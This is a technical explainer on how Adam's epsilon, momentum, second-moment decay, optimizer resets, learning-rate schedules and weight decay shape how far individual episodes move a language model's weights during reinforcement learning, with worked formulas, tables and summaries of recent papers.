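If g is much larger than ε, the step is close to α. If g is much smaller than ε, the step is close to (α/ε) × g. In that range, Adam acts like gradient descent with momentum and a learning rate of α/ε, so doubling every advantage doubles the movement.

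MiniMax had to deal with this problem when it used reinforcement learning to train a reasoning model with 456 billion parameters. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) reports that the gradients ranged from 10⁻¹⁸ to 10⁻⁵, and that most were smaller than 10⁻¹⁴. The gradients of successive steps were only weakly correlated.

MiniMax used AdamW and found that unsuitable settings could keep training from converging. It gives the example of the defaults in VeRL, a widely used reinforcement learning library, which set β₁ to 0.9, β₂ to 0.999 and epsilon to 10⁻⁸. MiniMax instead used 0.9, 0.95 and 10⁻¹⁵. The effect of the smaller epsilon can be worked out from the formula for steady gradients.

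| Steady gradient | Movement with epsilon 10⁻⁸ | Movement with epsilon 10⁻¹⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.999 of the learning rate | 1.000 of the learning rate |
| 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.000001 of the learning rate | 0.91 of the learning rate |
| 10⁻¹⁸ | 10⁻¹⁰ of the learning rate | 0.001 of the learning rate |

With the default epsilon, most of the model's weights would have moved by less than a millionth of the learning rate per step. With the smaller value, a steady gradient of 10⁻¹⁴ moves its weight almost as far as a gradient of 10⁻⁵, which is a billion times larger. The figure of 0.91 is too high for this run because successive gradients were only weakly correlated. If their signs were random, the typical movement would be closer to a fifth of the learning rate.

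Epsilon also determines whether the overall scale of the advantages matters. If a weight has a gradient of 10⁻¹⁴, doubling every gradient doubles the weight's movement when epsilon is 10⁻⁸, but increases it by only about 5% when epsilon is 10⁻¹⁵.

MiniMax changed β₂ and epsilon together, so its account does not show which change did more to fix the convergence problem. Epsilon is a strong candidate, since the default was a million times larger than most of the gradients. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* also uses an epsilon of 10⁻¹⁵, to avoid "epsilon underflow".

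This problem would not be visible in the logged length of the batch gradient. If all 456 billion entries were 10⁻¹⁴, the gradient's length would be about 7 × 10⁻⁹, and a single entry of 10⁻⁵ would be more than a thousand times larger than that. A few large entries can therefore account for almost all of the logged length while most of the weights barely move.

Clipping can make the problem worse. By the exact formula for rescaled gradients, a threshold that shrinks every batch gradient to a tenth of its size has the same effect as multiplying epsilon by ten. Dividing the loss by a larger number, such as the number of tokens in the batch, also makes epsilon larger relative to the gradients.

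Epsilon can also matter for some weights in a network and not others. *The Hidden Ratio in Adam* (2026) reports measurements from a 20-million-parameter language model. With epsilon at 10⁻⁶, the square root of the second moment was at or below epsilon for roughly 40% to 71% of entries in the input embedding (the table that turns tokens into numbers) and 38% to 63% of entries in the output layer. Even with epsilon at 10⁻⁸, the root was below epsilon for some entries in both.

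Epsilon's effect on overall performance can still be small. In *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026), changing epsilon between 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻⁶ moved a language model's loss by less than 0.07 at the best learning rate. At 10⁻⁴ the loss rose by 0.10 in a narrow network and 0.30 in a wider one, as AdamW began to behave like SGD. Both papers studied training on text, where gradients may be much larger than in MiniMax's run.

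A large epsilon is sometimes useful because it preserves differences in gradient size. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) describes a method that learns how much each part of a network contributes to its output. When those parts were individual neurons, Adam with the default epsilon did worse than SGD because Adam's rescaling removed useful information about gradient size. Raising epsilon to 10⁻² and retuning the learning rate fixed this.

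### Effective learning rates measured in reinforcement learning

To update a weight, Adam multiplies its average gradient by an effective learning rate, α / (√v̂ + ε), which can be far larger than the nominal rate α. *Revisiting the Adam-SGD Gap in LLM Pre-Training* (2026) found that Adam's effective rates in language-model pre-training were 100 to 10,000 times those of SGD, although Adam's nominal rate was much lower than SGD's.

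*Do We Need Adam?* (2026) reports measurements of second moments and effective rates in reinforcement learning. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model with AdamW, once using GRPO on programming problems and once using supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. Both runs used a nominal learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and an update batch of 256. At step 50, they recorded the optimizer state for 430 million of the weights.

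The standard deviation of √v across weights was 2.29 × 10⁻⁷ in reinforcement learning and 5.11 × 10⁻⁶ in supervised fine-tuning, about 22 times as large. Mukherjee and colleagues argue that if √v is similar for all weights, dividing by it has nearly the same effect as using a single learning rate. They take the smaller spread as a sign that Adam's rescaling may matter much less in reinforcement learning.

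But the standard deviation depends on the overall size of the gradients, which Adam cancels. If every √v in the supervised run were 22 times smaller, the standard deviation would also be 22 times smaller, but the ratios between the weights' effective learning rates would stay the same, apart from epsilon's effect. Mukherjee and colleagues describe the reinforcement learning values as both lower and more concentrated. The lower values alone would reduce the standard deviation, so the 22-fold difference does not show how much more even the effective learning rates were in the reinforcement learning run.

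Their measurements of effective rates at step 50 of a GRPO run on programming problems ranged from about 0.1 to 100, with most between 1 and 10. The same small push would therefore move a weight at the top of the full range about a thousand times as far as one at the bottom. Even between 1 and 10, the difference can be tenfold. This variation is too large to ignore when estimating one episode's effect on particular weights.

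The top of the range is also the highest rate that the settings allow. With a nominal rate of 10⁻⁶ and an epsilon of 10⁻⁸, no effective rate can exceed 100, however small the second moment. Weights near that limit have a √v well below epsilon, so a smaller epsilon would have made the range wider. (The paper's appendix gives one version of the formula with epsilon inside the square root, which would limit the rate to 0.01. Only the version with epsilon outside fits the reported range.)

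Showing that the rescaling is more even in reinforcement learning would require comparing relative spreads, such as the ratio of high to low effective rates in each run. The rescaling may still be more even, since most of the rates in the GRPO run lie within a factor of ten. Mukherjee and colleagues' stronger evidence is that models trained with SGD reached similar scores, but the two optimizers could do that without moving the same weights by the same amounts.

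Effective rates between 1 and 10 correspond to a √v between about 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶, so the default epsilon was small relative to √v for most weights in this run, and Adam cancelled most of the advantages' overall scale. In MiniMax's run, where most gradients were below 10⁻¹⁴, the same epsilon would have left most updates proportional to that scale. Determining which case applies requires comparing the epsilon in the configuration file with the second moments in the saved optimizer state.

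## Momentum and shifts in gradient scale: accounting for earlier batches

Adam applies only a tenth of a batch's gradient at the step where the batch arrives. The rest stays in the first moment, which many papers call momentum, and moves the weights at later steps, so each update combines gradients from many batches. The second moment averages over more steps than the first, so how far an episode moves the weights also depends on how large the gradients were hundreds of steps earlier.

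### How one episode's gradient spreads over later steps

With β₁ at 0.9, the first moment is

m_t = 0.1 g_t + 0.09 g_(t−1) + 0.081 g_(t−2) + 0.0729 g_(t−3) + …

An episode from step s therefore moves a weight, k steps later, by

α_(s+k) × 0.1 × 0.9^k × A g / (√v̂_(s+k) + ε).

As before, A g is the episode's contribution to that weight's gradient, but the learning rate and the second moment are those of the later step. (The formula leaves out the bias correction to m.)

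The coefficients 0.1, 0.09, 0.081 and so on add up to 1. If the learning rate and the denominator stay constant, the episode eventually moves the weight as far as it would without momentum. About half of the movement happens within seven steps and 90% within 22. If the learning rate falls during these steps, the later contributions shrink in proportion.

A run ends before its latest batches have had their full effect on the weights. The last batch gets only a tenth of its effect, and a batch ten steps before the end gets 69%. An episode's position also matters when a trainer takes several optimizer steps on one set of episodes. With eight steps per set, as in INTELLECT-2, an episode in the first step has had 57% of its effect by the end of the eighth, and an episode in the last step has had 10%.

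### Movement when every advantage is zero

If every advantage in a batch is zero and there is no penalty for drifting from a reference model, the gradient is zero. Plain gradient descent would leave the weights unchanged, but Adam keeps moving them.

A zero gradient multiplies m by 0.9 and v by 0.999, so the update is 0.9/√0.999, or about 0.90, times the previous one. If zero-gradient batches follow a long run of steady gradients, when the update equals the learning rate, the weight moves by 0.90 of the learning rate on the first zero batch and 0.35 on the tenth. If the zero batches continued indefinitely, the weight would move by about nine times the learning rate in total, all of it due to earlier episodes.

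The same thing happens to a single weight whose gradient is zero in an otherwise normal batch, such as a weight in the input embedding of a rare token that no episode in the batch contains. In PyTorch, the optimizer skips a weight whose gradient is missing but still moves one whose gradient is zero.

Momentum can also outweigh a batch whose gradient has the opposite sign. If a weight's gradient has long been +1 and the next batch's gradient is −3, the first moment becomes 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, and the weight keeps moving up. A single batch would need a gradient of −9 to stop it. The episodes in the −3 batch still reduce how far the weight moves up.

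### How well momentum matches the new gradient

Delayed movement matters less if neighbouring batches push the weights in the same direction. Mukherjee and colleagues measured this with the cosine similarity between the momentum and the new gradient, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. The similarity was 0.997 in supervised fine-tuning and −0.007 in reinforcement learning.

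Mukherjee and colleagues took both figures from a single snapshot, with the same model, training step and settings as their measurements of the second moment. The supervised run trained the model to imitate code that had scored at least 0.9 on tests. The researchers recorded the first moment after the update and subtracted the current gradient's share, so they compared the new gradient only with earlier ones.

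One proposed explanation for the low alignment in reinforcement learning is that the changing policy changes both the data and the objective. Noise could produce the same result even if the objective never changed. If each batch gradient is a fixed vector plus independent random noise 25 times as long, the expected cosine is about 0.007. By the same calculation, a cosine of 0.997 requires noise less than a tenth as long as the fixed vector, which is remarkably little for batches of different examples. More snapshots would help establish how typical either figure is.

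Whatever its cause, near-zero alignment makes it hard to attribute a change in the network to the latest batch. If successive gradients are mutually perpendicular and equally long, the newest one supplies only 19% of the first moment's squared length, and earlier batches supply the rest. Comparing the policy just before and after an update would therefore mostly measure the effects of earlier episodes. The same comparison would be less misleading in the supervised run, because the gradients from earlier batches pointed in nearly the same direction as the newest one.

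Perpendicular gradients do not cancel each other, so an episode still affects the weights over the following steps even when alignment is low. Its effect is mixed with those of unrelated batches.

### A sudden rise in gradient size

Adam's two moments adapt to a change in gradient size at different speeds. With the default decay rates, the first moment averages over roughly the last 10 steps and the second over roughly the last 1,000, so after a sudden rise in gradient size, the numerator of the update grows well before the denominator.

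Ellis, Jackson and colleagues (2024), in *Adam on Local Time*, worked out the result for a simple case. A weight's gradient has been g for a long time, then changes to k × g and stays there. At the nth step after the change, the update as a multiple of the learning rate is

[β₁ⁿ + k(1 − β₁ⁿ)] / √[β₂ⁿ + k²(1 − β₂ⁿ)],

if epsilon is negligible. The numerator is the first moment divided by g. Old gradients supply a share β₁ⁿ of it and new ones supply the rest. The denominator does the same for the squares.

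When k is very large, the old gradients hardly matter and the formula becomes

(1 − β₁ⁿ) / √(1 − β₂ⁿ).

With the default decay rates, the first update is about 3.2 times the learning rate, the same as for a weight that receives its first gradient late in a run. The update peaks at about 6.6 times the learning rate on the twelfth step, when the numerator has reached 0.72 and the denominator 0.11. It then declines slowly towards the learning rate as the second moment grows.

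The same formula applies when gradients shrink (k < 1) and when a series of gradients is zero (k = 0). The table gives updates as multiples of the learning rate.

| β₁ and β₂ | First update after a very large rise | Largest update after the rise | Smallest update after a tenfold fall | Tenth update with zero gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.999 | 3.2 | 6.6 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 and 0.95 | 0.45 | 1.1 | 0.29 | 0.45 |
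| 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.32 | Never above 1 | 0.58 | 0.59 |

MiniMax's choice of 0.95 for β₂ would thus have removed nearly all of the overshoot. Equal decay rates prevent it entirely, because m and √v then average the same gradients with the same weights, and the square of an average cannot exceed the average of the squares. *The Hidden Ratio in Adam* proves that only equal decay rates prevent overshoot for every sequence of gradients. However, lowering β₂ also makes the movement of the model's weights fade more slowly when the advantage is zero, because the denominator shrinks along with the numerator.

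The 6.6 figure is a worst case. A tenfold rise gives a peak of 5.2 times the learning rate, and a doubling gives a peak of 1.9. All these peaks assume that the new gradients keep the same sign. The low alignment in reinforcement learning suggests that the signs may be nearly random. With random signs, a very large rise still gives a first update of 3.2 times the learning rate, but the typical size falls to about 2.0 by the twelfth step, still far above the 0.23 typical of random signs in a steady run.

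The overshoot is also smaller early in a run, when each new batch has more weight in the corrected second moment. If a very large rise in gradient scale comes after 100 steady steps, the first update is about 0.98 times the learning rate and the peak is about 2.1 times the learning rate.

Because of the overshoot, an episode at the twelfth step after a very large and lasting rise in gradient scale has about seven times the immediate effect of an identical episode at the thousandth step. The denominator is still small at the twelfth step and has grown by the thousandth.

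### A sudden fall, and runs shorter than Adam's memory

When gradients suddenly shrink, the first few updates still come mostly from the old, larger gradients. If gradients fall to a tenth of their previous size, the next update is still 0.91 times the learning rate. Once the old momentum has faded, the updates are too small because the denominator still reflects the earlier gradients. The update takes about 3,500 steps to recover to half the learning rate with the default decay rates, or about 70 steps with β₂ at 0.95.

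Many reinforcement learning runs end long before such a recovery. Mukherjee and colleagues ran their main GRPO comparisons for 270 steps and a longer one for 500. With β₂ at 0.999, the first batch's squared gradient still has 76% as much weight in the second moment at step 270 as the newest one. If gradients fell to a tenth of their size at step 100 of a 500-step run, the final update would be about 0.24 times the learning rate, even if every later gradient had the same sign.

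Such falls are plausible when a language model improves, because more prompts get all-correct responses, which have zero advantage, and the gradient of a token's log-probability tends to shrink as the token becomes more likely. Adam would eventually compensate by raising the effective learning rate, but a short run with β₂ at 0.999 leaves little time for that. Later in such a run, Adam acts much like gradient descent with momentum and a nearly fixed learning rate for each weight, so differences in gradient size between steps largely carry over to the weight changes.

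### Restarting Adam's step count

Ellis and colleagues trace the overshoot to bias correction. Adam's correction depends on the number of steps since training began, so it has faded by the time a later change in the objective brings larger gradients. Their variant, Adam-Rel, resets the step count to zero whenever the objective changes but keeps both moments. In PPO, the reset happens each time the policy collects new episodes.

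After a very large rise in gradient size, Adam-Rel keeps the update close to the learning rate. If the gradients do not change, however, restarting the count makes the updates smaller. The first is 0.32 times the learning rate, and the twelfth is 0.15 times. An episode in the first update after a restart therefore has about twice the immediate effect of an episode with an equal gradient in the twelfth. Ellis and colleagues compare this shrinking to a learning-rate schedule and suggest it may partly explain why the method works.

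Adam-Rel was tested on Atari video games and on Craftax-Classic, a survival game in which the player collects resources and makes tools. With DQN, an algorithm that learns to predict the future reward of each action, Adam-Rel scored 65.7% of human performance on a ten-game benchmark, compared with 28.8% for Adam. With PPO, it beat Adam on 33 of 55 Atari games. At the 75th percentile of scores, it reached 338% of human performance, compared with 220% for Adam.

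On Craftax-Classic, agents trained with the two optimizers unlocked similar numbers of achievements. Agents trained with Adam-Rel did better on a score that gives more weight to rare achievements, and on the two hardest achievements, collecting diamonds and eating a plant.

For PPO on Atari, Adam-Rel used a learning rate eight times as high as Adam's and a clipping threshold ten times as high. The higher learning rate offsets Adam-Rel's smaller updates. Because these settings also differed, the results compare two complete configurations and don't isolate the effect of the step count.

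On Craftax-Classic, the measured gradient size also changed much less than in the worst case. Under Adam, the gradient's length rose by about 29% after the policy collected new episodes, then fell below its starting level. Even a lasting rise of 29% would increase the update by at most 27%. The success of Adam-Rel is therefore weak evidence that large overshoots are common. Repeatedly reducing the step size could explain some of Adam-Rel's benefit.

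### Gradients that grow gradually

A slow change in gradient size can also have a lasting effect on the size of the update. If a gradient grows by 1% per step without changing sign, the second-moment estimate always lags behind the squared gradient. With the default decay rates, the update settles at about 4.2 times the learning rate. With β₂ at 0.95, it settles at about 1.08 times, and with both decay rates at 0.9, it stays just below the learning rate.

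Fernández-Hernández, Pérez-Corral and colleagues (2026), in *Why β1 = β2 Is Dynamically Special in Adam*, isolate this effect in a general formula. For a gradient that keeps its sign and changes slowly, the update is approximately

sign of g × [1 + (τ₂ − τ₁) × relative growth of |g| per step],

where τ₁ and τ₂ are the memory lengths of the two moments in steps. The default decay rates give a difference of about 990 steps, so growth of only 0.01% per step makes the update roughly 10% larger. A gradient that shrinks at the same rate makes it roughly 10% smaller. If the decay rates are equal, the difference is zero and the term vanishes.

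Researchers trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits and split its updates into components. With β₁ at 0.9 and β₂ at 0.999, the lag between the moments accounted for 45% of the total size of the components, and the gradient's sign for 42%. With both at 0.9, the sign accounted for 98%. The measurement covered only weights whose gradients had kept the same sign for 1,000 steps, and each gradient was computed from the full dataset. Gradients in reinforcement learning are much noisier, so the lag's share could be different. Across six image and language tasks, equal decay rates usually gave the smoothest sequence of update sizes, but none of the tasks used reinforcement learning.

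In robot control, the policy often chooses an action by adding random variation to a preferred value. Training tends to reduce that variation, which gives a reason to expect gradients to grow. Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, prove that under mild conditions the expected gradient length in PPO grows at least in inverse proportion to the standard deviation of this variation. Halving the standard deviation at least doubles their lower bound on the gradient length. In a simulated robot arm, the measured relationship was slightly steeper than inverse proportion.

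They also reproduced an earlier experiment in which a four-legged simulated robot has to cope with changing friction. Ordinary PPO eventually collapsed. Setting both decay rates to 0.99 only delayed the collapse. This fits their finding that less random variation also makes the objective more sharply curved, since equal decay rates stop the denominator from lagging behind growing gradients but don't reduce the curvature. Lowering the learning rate in proportion to the square of the standard deviation prevented the collapse, but the reward levelled off at about half of what other methods achieved.

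This result does not apply directly to language models, where a token's gradient tends to shrink as the model becomes more certain about that token. Gradients can still grow for other reasons, as they did in INTELLECT-2.

### Clearing the optimizer state

Trainers can also reset outdated moments to zero. In *Resetting the Optimizer in Deep RL*, Asadi, Fakoor and Sabach (2023) tested this on algorithms that predict future reward. These algorithms train towards predictions from a target network, a second copy of the network that stays fixed for thousands of steps at a time. The objective changes each time the target network does. Asadi and colleagues reset both moments and the step count at each change, and the median score across 55 Atari games improved.

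Clearing only the second moment gave much of the benefit, while clearing only the first was not effective. This is consistent with the second moment retaining information from earlier batches for much longer.

Asadi and colleagues argue that old gradients contaminate the moments. They report a cosine of 0.389 between the first moment and the gradient just before a target change, and −0.002 just after. The 0.389 may be weak evidence that batches agree, because the first moment in their pseudocode already includes the current gradient. That alone would give a cosine of about 0.44 if all the gradients were perpendicular and equally long. The −0.002 is too low for the first moment to have included the new gradient in the same way, so the two measurements may not be comparable.

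Ellis and colleagues found that full resets hurt performance. With DQN, full resets scored 23.5% of human performance, compared with 28.8% for ordinary Adam, and with PPO on Craftax-Classic they did much worse. The DQN experiments differed from those of Asadi and colleagues in their games, settings and length of training. PPO takes far fewer steps between resets, so the optimizer has less time to rebuild its averages. The benefit of a reset seems to depend on how often it happens and on the algorithm.

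*ProRL*, a 2025 method for long reinforcement learning runs on language models, periodically replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the policy and clears the optimizer state at the same time. It replaces the reference because, as *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains, the penalty for drifting from a fixed reference grows as the policy moves away, until it dominates training.

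*Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes a similar reset of both the reference and the optimizer state after a sharp drop in scores on programming problems, or after progress stalled and the distance from the reference jumped. This restored stability, but because both were reset together, the recovery does not show that clearing the optimizer state helped. In a later version of the method, NVIDIA replaces the reference every 200 to 500 steps, or when training runs into trouble, but keeps the optimizer state.

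A reset affects episodes both before and after it. Clearing the first moment discards the weight changes that earlier batches had yet to cause. The last batch before the reset loses 90% of its effect, and a batch ten steps earlier loses 31%. Resuming a run from a checkpoint without the optimizer state has the same effect.

The next update depends on what the trainer clears. The table gives the typical update as a multiple of the learning rate, assuming the default decay rates, a long run and gradients of constant size.

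| What the trainer clears | Gradients keep their sign | Signs are random |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0.23 |
| Both moments and the step count | 1 | 1 |
| Both moments, but not the step count | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Only the step count, as in Adam-Rel | 0.32 | 0.07 |

With noisy gradients, a full reset therefore makes the next update about four times its usual size. The excess fades as the averages accumulate gradients again, and by the tenth step the typical update has fallen to 0.33 of the learning rate. The first batch after the reset also has an unusually large total effect. Bias correction raises its coefficients in the first three updates from 0.1, 0.09 and 0.081 to 1, 0.47 and 0.30, and the sum over all updates from 1 to about 3. If the learning rate and denominator stay steady, an episode in that batch moves the weights about three times as far as an identical episode later.

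## Learning-rate schedules and weight decay: comparing the same advantage early and late in training

Adam multiplies its ratio of running averages by the learning rate to get the weight change, and many runs vary the learning rate during training. If two episodes contribute the same gradient and Adam's denominator is the same for both, their weight changes differ only by the ratio of the two learning rates. Under one common schedule, an episode near the start of a run moves the weights about 40 times as far as an identical episode near the end.

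### Schedules and their factors

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual formulas, in which t is the current step, T is the length of the run and α_max is the highest learning rate.

- Constant: α_t = α_max.
- Linear decay: α_t = α_max (1 − t/T).
- Cosine decay: α_t = α_min + ½ (α_max − α_min)(1 + cos(πt/T)), where α_min is the final rate.
- Warmup-stable-decay: the rate stays constant for about 80% of the run and then falls quickly.

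Any of these schedules can follow a warm-up, which is usually linear, with α_t = α_max × t/W for the first W steps. The table gives the learning rate at each point as a fraction of its peak, which is the factor by which the schedule scales an identical gradient.

| Schedule | 1% of the run | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Linear to zero | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Cosine to zero | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.024 |
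| Cosine to 10% of the peak | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.12 |
| Warm-up for 10% of the run, then cosine to 15% of the peak | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.18 |
| Constant for 80% of the run, then linear to zero | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |

During warm-up, momentum delays an episode's effect while the learning rate is rising. The delay averages nine steps when β₁ is 0.9, so in a 100-step warm-up, an episode at step 10 gets an average factor of about 0.19 instead of 0.10, ignoring bias correction.

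### How far the weights can travel

The learning-rate schedule largely determines how far the weights can move, because Adam cancels the overall size of the gradients. A weight whose gradient never changes sign moves by about the learning rate at each step. Over 500 steps at a constant learning rate of 10⁻⁶, it moves about 0.0005. Linear or cosine decay from the same peak to zero over those steps halves that distance.

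Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* uses the same reasoning for low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method that trains two small matrices alongside each large one and leaves the original weights fixed. The number of steps needed to change an entry in these small matrices substantially is roughly the entry's initial size divided by the learning rate.

The advantages still affect how far a weight moves, because they affect how consistently the gradient keeps the same sign. If the sign is random from batch to batch, after 500 steps a weight is typically only about 22 learning rates from where it started, compared with 500 for a steady gradient.

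### What recent recipes use

Many recent recipes for language models keep the learning rate constant, sometimes after a short warm-up. ScaleRL, the recipe in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, raises the rate to 5 × 10⁻⁷ over 100 steps and keeps it there. In a run of 7,400 steps, as long as its longest, an episode at the 1% mark would get a factor of 0.74, and every episode after the first 1.4% would get a factor of 1. *Tmax* (2026), a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, uses a constant rate of 10⁻⁶ for 500 steps. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) uses the same rate for several kinds of agent, and *Not only where, But when* (2026), a study of how credit assignment should change over a run, also uses it. The GRPO runs in *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026) use neither warm-up nor decay.

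The same model can go through several learning-rate schedules before and during reinforcement learning. In the pipeline of *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), the rate falls linearly to zero at the end of pre-training, follows a cosine schedule during supervised fine-tuning and stays constant during GRPO.

Some recent runs still decay the learning rate. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) uses cosine decay from 10⁻⁶ over 140 steps, and *Leum-VL Technical Report* (2026) uses cosine decay from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷. *Geometry-Preserving Orthonormal Initialization for Low-Rank Adaptation in RLVR* (2026) uses a constant rate in its main runs and cosine decay in a second set of runs with otherwise matching settings. A reader comparing early and late episodes therefore has to check the schedule for that particular run.

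The main argument for a constant learning rate is that linear and cosine decay require a planned end, and trainers seldom know in advance how long a reinforcement learning run will last because they often stop when performance levels off. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes the same difficulty in pre-training, where extending a cosine run changes its schedule and a checkpoint from the middle has already gone through part of the decay. The team kept the main run at a constant rate and applied decay only to a copy, whenever they needed a finished model. A constant rate also suits ScaleRL's method of predicting the second half of a run from the first, because the first half does not depend on the planned length.

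*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* adds that the learning rate is already so low that further decay makes updates "invisible". A falling rate can indeed stop the served copy of the weights from changing, once the updates are too small to survive rounding. The guide also argues that PPO already adjusts its effective step through the penalty for drifting from a reference model, but this does not apply to recipes such as *Tmax* that set the penalty to zero.

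*Loop the Loopies!* (2026) used a constant learning rate in pre-training because decay can reduce the influence of the high-quality text that comes last. In reinforcement learning, decay would likewise reduce the weight change from episodes the policy produces once it has become good at the task.

### Whether decay improves the result

Kazakov and Javat (2026), in *Structure Over Scale*, report that constant learning rates made GRPO collapse at a batch size of 64. In the run they show, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on mathematics problems improved until about step 200, but its reward had fallen to nearly zero by step 280. Warming up the learning rate over the first 10% of the run, then using cosine decay to 15% of the peak, prevented the collapse. They suggest that large updates late in training are dangerous because the advantage estimates can become unstable by then.

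Kazakov and Javat's schedule also lowers the average rate to about 57% of the peak, so a lower constant rate might have worked as well. They do not recommend the schedule for every batch size, and they note that Thinking Machines found constant rates stable with large batches.

Earlier results on simulated robots were also mixed. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom et al., 2020) found that lowering Adam's learning rate over training was one of several code-level details that PPO needed to reach its highest rewards. Andrychowicz et al. (2021) trained more than 250,000 agents to compare design choices and concluded that linear decay may help slightly but is of secondary importance. Both studies trained small networks from random starting weights, so they are weak evidence about pretrained language models.

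### The size of an update and its effect at the end

A schedule's factor scales a weight change when it is made. How much of that change remains at the end of training depends on the updates from later batches.

Suppose an episode moves a weight away from the value that later batches push it toward. Each later step removes 1% of the remaining displacement at the peak learning rate and 0.5% at half that rate. The table tracks episodes with identical gradients through a 500-step run, with the initial displacement from an episode at the peak rate set to 1.

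| Episode's position | Constant rate: at first | Constant rate: at the end | Linear decay: at first | Linear decay: at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of the run | 1 | 0.007 | 0.99 | 0.085 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| 90% | 1 | 0.61 | 0.10 | 0.098 |

With a constant learning rate, all three episodes change the weight equally at first, but the late one has by far the largest effect on its final value. With linear decay, the middle episode has the largest effect. The early episode causes a bigger initial change, but later steps undo most of it, while the late episode causes only a small change, nearly all of which remains.

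This calculation assumes that the early episode does not affect the value towards which later batches move the weights. In reinforcement learning, however, an early update also changes which episodes the policy generates next. In the two-action example, one update raised the probability of an unlikely action from 0.1 to 0.117. The chance that a group of eight responses contains that action at least once would rise from 57% to 63%. If only that action earns a reward, more groups will have non-zero advantages, and later updates can strengthen the action further. An early episode can therefore have a large effect on the final policy even if little of its own displacement remains.

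Nikishin and colleagues (2022) studied an extreme form of this in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a simulated robot's network very heavily on its first 100 steps of experience, and it did not recover even after much new experience. In another experiment, a fresh network learned well from data that a struggling agent had collected, so the data were not the problem. Periodically resetting part or all of the network while keeping the stored experience improved performance on several benchmarks. These algorithms train on stored experience many times, while language-model recipes usually use each episode for only one or a few updates and so have less opportunity to overfit in this way.

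Evidence about order effects in language models is mostly indirect. Kazakov and Javat trained the same model with three random seeds, and full fine-tuning scored 77.3%, 77.7% and 64.5%. The third seed was also the worst for nearly all the adapter methods they compared, which suggests a shared cause. If the seed determined the order of the prompts, that order could be the cause, but the seed may have changed other things too. A direct test would train copies of one model on the same prompts in different orders and hold everything else fixed.

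Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, found that choosing prompts differently helped mostly early in training. Favouring prompts with a predicted success rate near one half raised the final accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model by 0.8 percentage points for the same number of generated tokens. Ordinary GRPO with twice the initial learning rate came within half a point of this gain, so larger early steps achieved much of what better-chosen prompts did.

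Differences between early and late episodes can also come from clipping rather than the learning rate. In *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) tracked how closely changes in the probability of correct responses followed their advantages. The correlation rose between steps 400 and 600. It then fell towards negative values under fixed limits on the probability ratios, as more tokens reached those limits, but stayed above 0.8 under limits that widened for larger advantages. Switching an existing run to these wider limits at step 600 preserved the correlation, which is good evidence that the fixed limits caused the decline.

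### Weight decay as movement without reward

At each step, AdamW makes Adam's usual update and also shrinks every weight towards zero, whatever the rewards were. It does this by multiplying the weight by 1 − αλ, where α is the learning rate and λ is the weight-decay coefficient. With a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and a λ of 0.01, each step shrinks a weight by one part in a hundred million, which adds up to 0.0005% over 500 steps. *OpenClaw-RL* uses a λ of 0.1, which raises the total to only 0.005%.

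Decay is much stronger in pre-training because the learning rate is higher. The larger model in *Loop the Loopies!* used a peak rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ and a λ of 0.1. At those settings, decay alone would shrink a weight by 26% in 10,000 steps.

Weight decay is usually negligible next to Adam's updates in reinforcement learning. For a weight of 0.02 and a decay coefficient λ of 0.01, decay moves the weight by 0.0002 times the learning rate per step, while Adam typically moves it by 0.23 times the learning rate when gradient signs are random. Decay always acts in the same direction, while noisy updates partly cancel, but over 500 steps decay still adds up to only 0.1 times the learning rate, compared with about 22 times for the noisy updates. The learning rate multiplies both movements, so changing it does not alter their ratio at any single step.

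Weights with very small gradients can be an exception. With the default epsilon of 10⁻⁸, a steady gradient of 10⁻¹⁴, typical of MiniMax's run, moves a weight by a millionth of the learning rate. Weight decay with λ = 0.01 would then move a weight of 0.02 about 200 times as far as the reward-driven update.

Weight decay has a different effect under LoRA. It shrinks only the added matrices, not the original weights, so it pulls the model back towards its state before reinforcement learning.

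### Weight norms and the relative size of a step

The same weight change can also have less effect if the weights are larger. Modern networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale the signals passing through them, so doubling all the weights in a matrix before such a layer often leaves the network's output unchanged. In that case, only the matrix's direction, meaning the ratios between its weights, affects the output. A small step of length d, perpendicular to a weight vector of length R, turns that vector by roughly d/R, so doubling R halves the turn.

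Under plain gradient descent, doubling R cuts the turn to a quarter, because the gradient is also half as long. Adam cancels the change in gradient size, so doubling R only halves the turn.

*On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies this relative step in pre-training. Without weight decay, each update tends to lengthen the weight vector slightly, so the relative step eventually falls in proportion to 1/√t even at a constant learning rate. High learning rates make the weights grow faster. In a 64-million-parameter model, the relative steps for different high rates converged, and the final losses were nearly the same.

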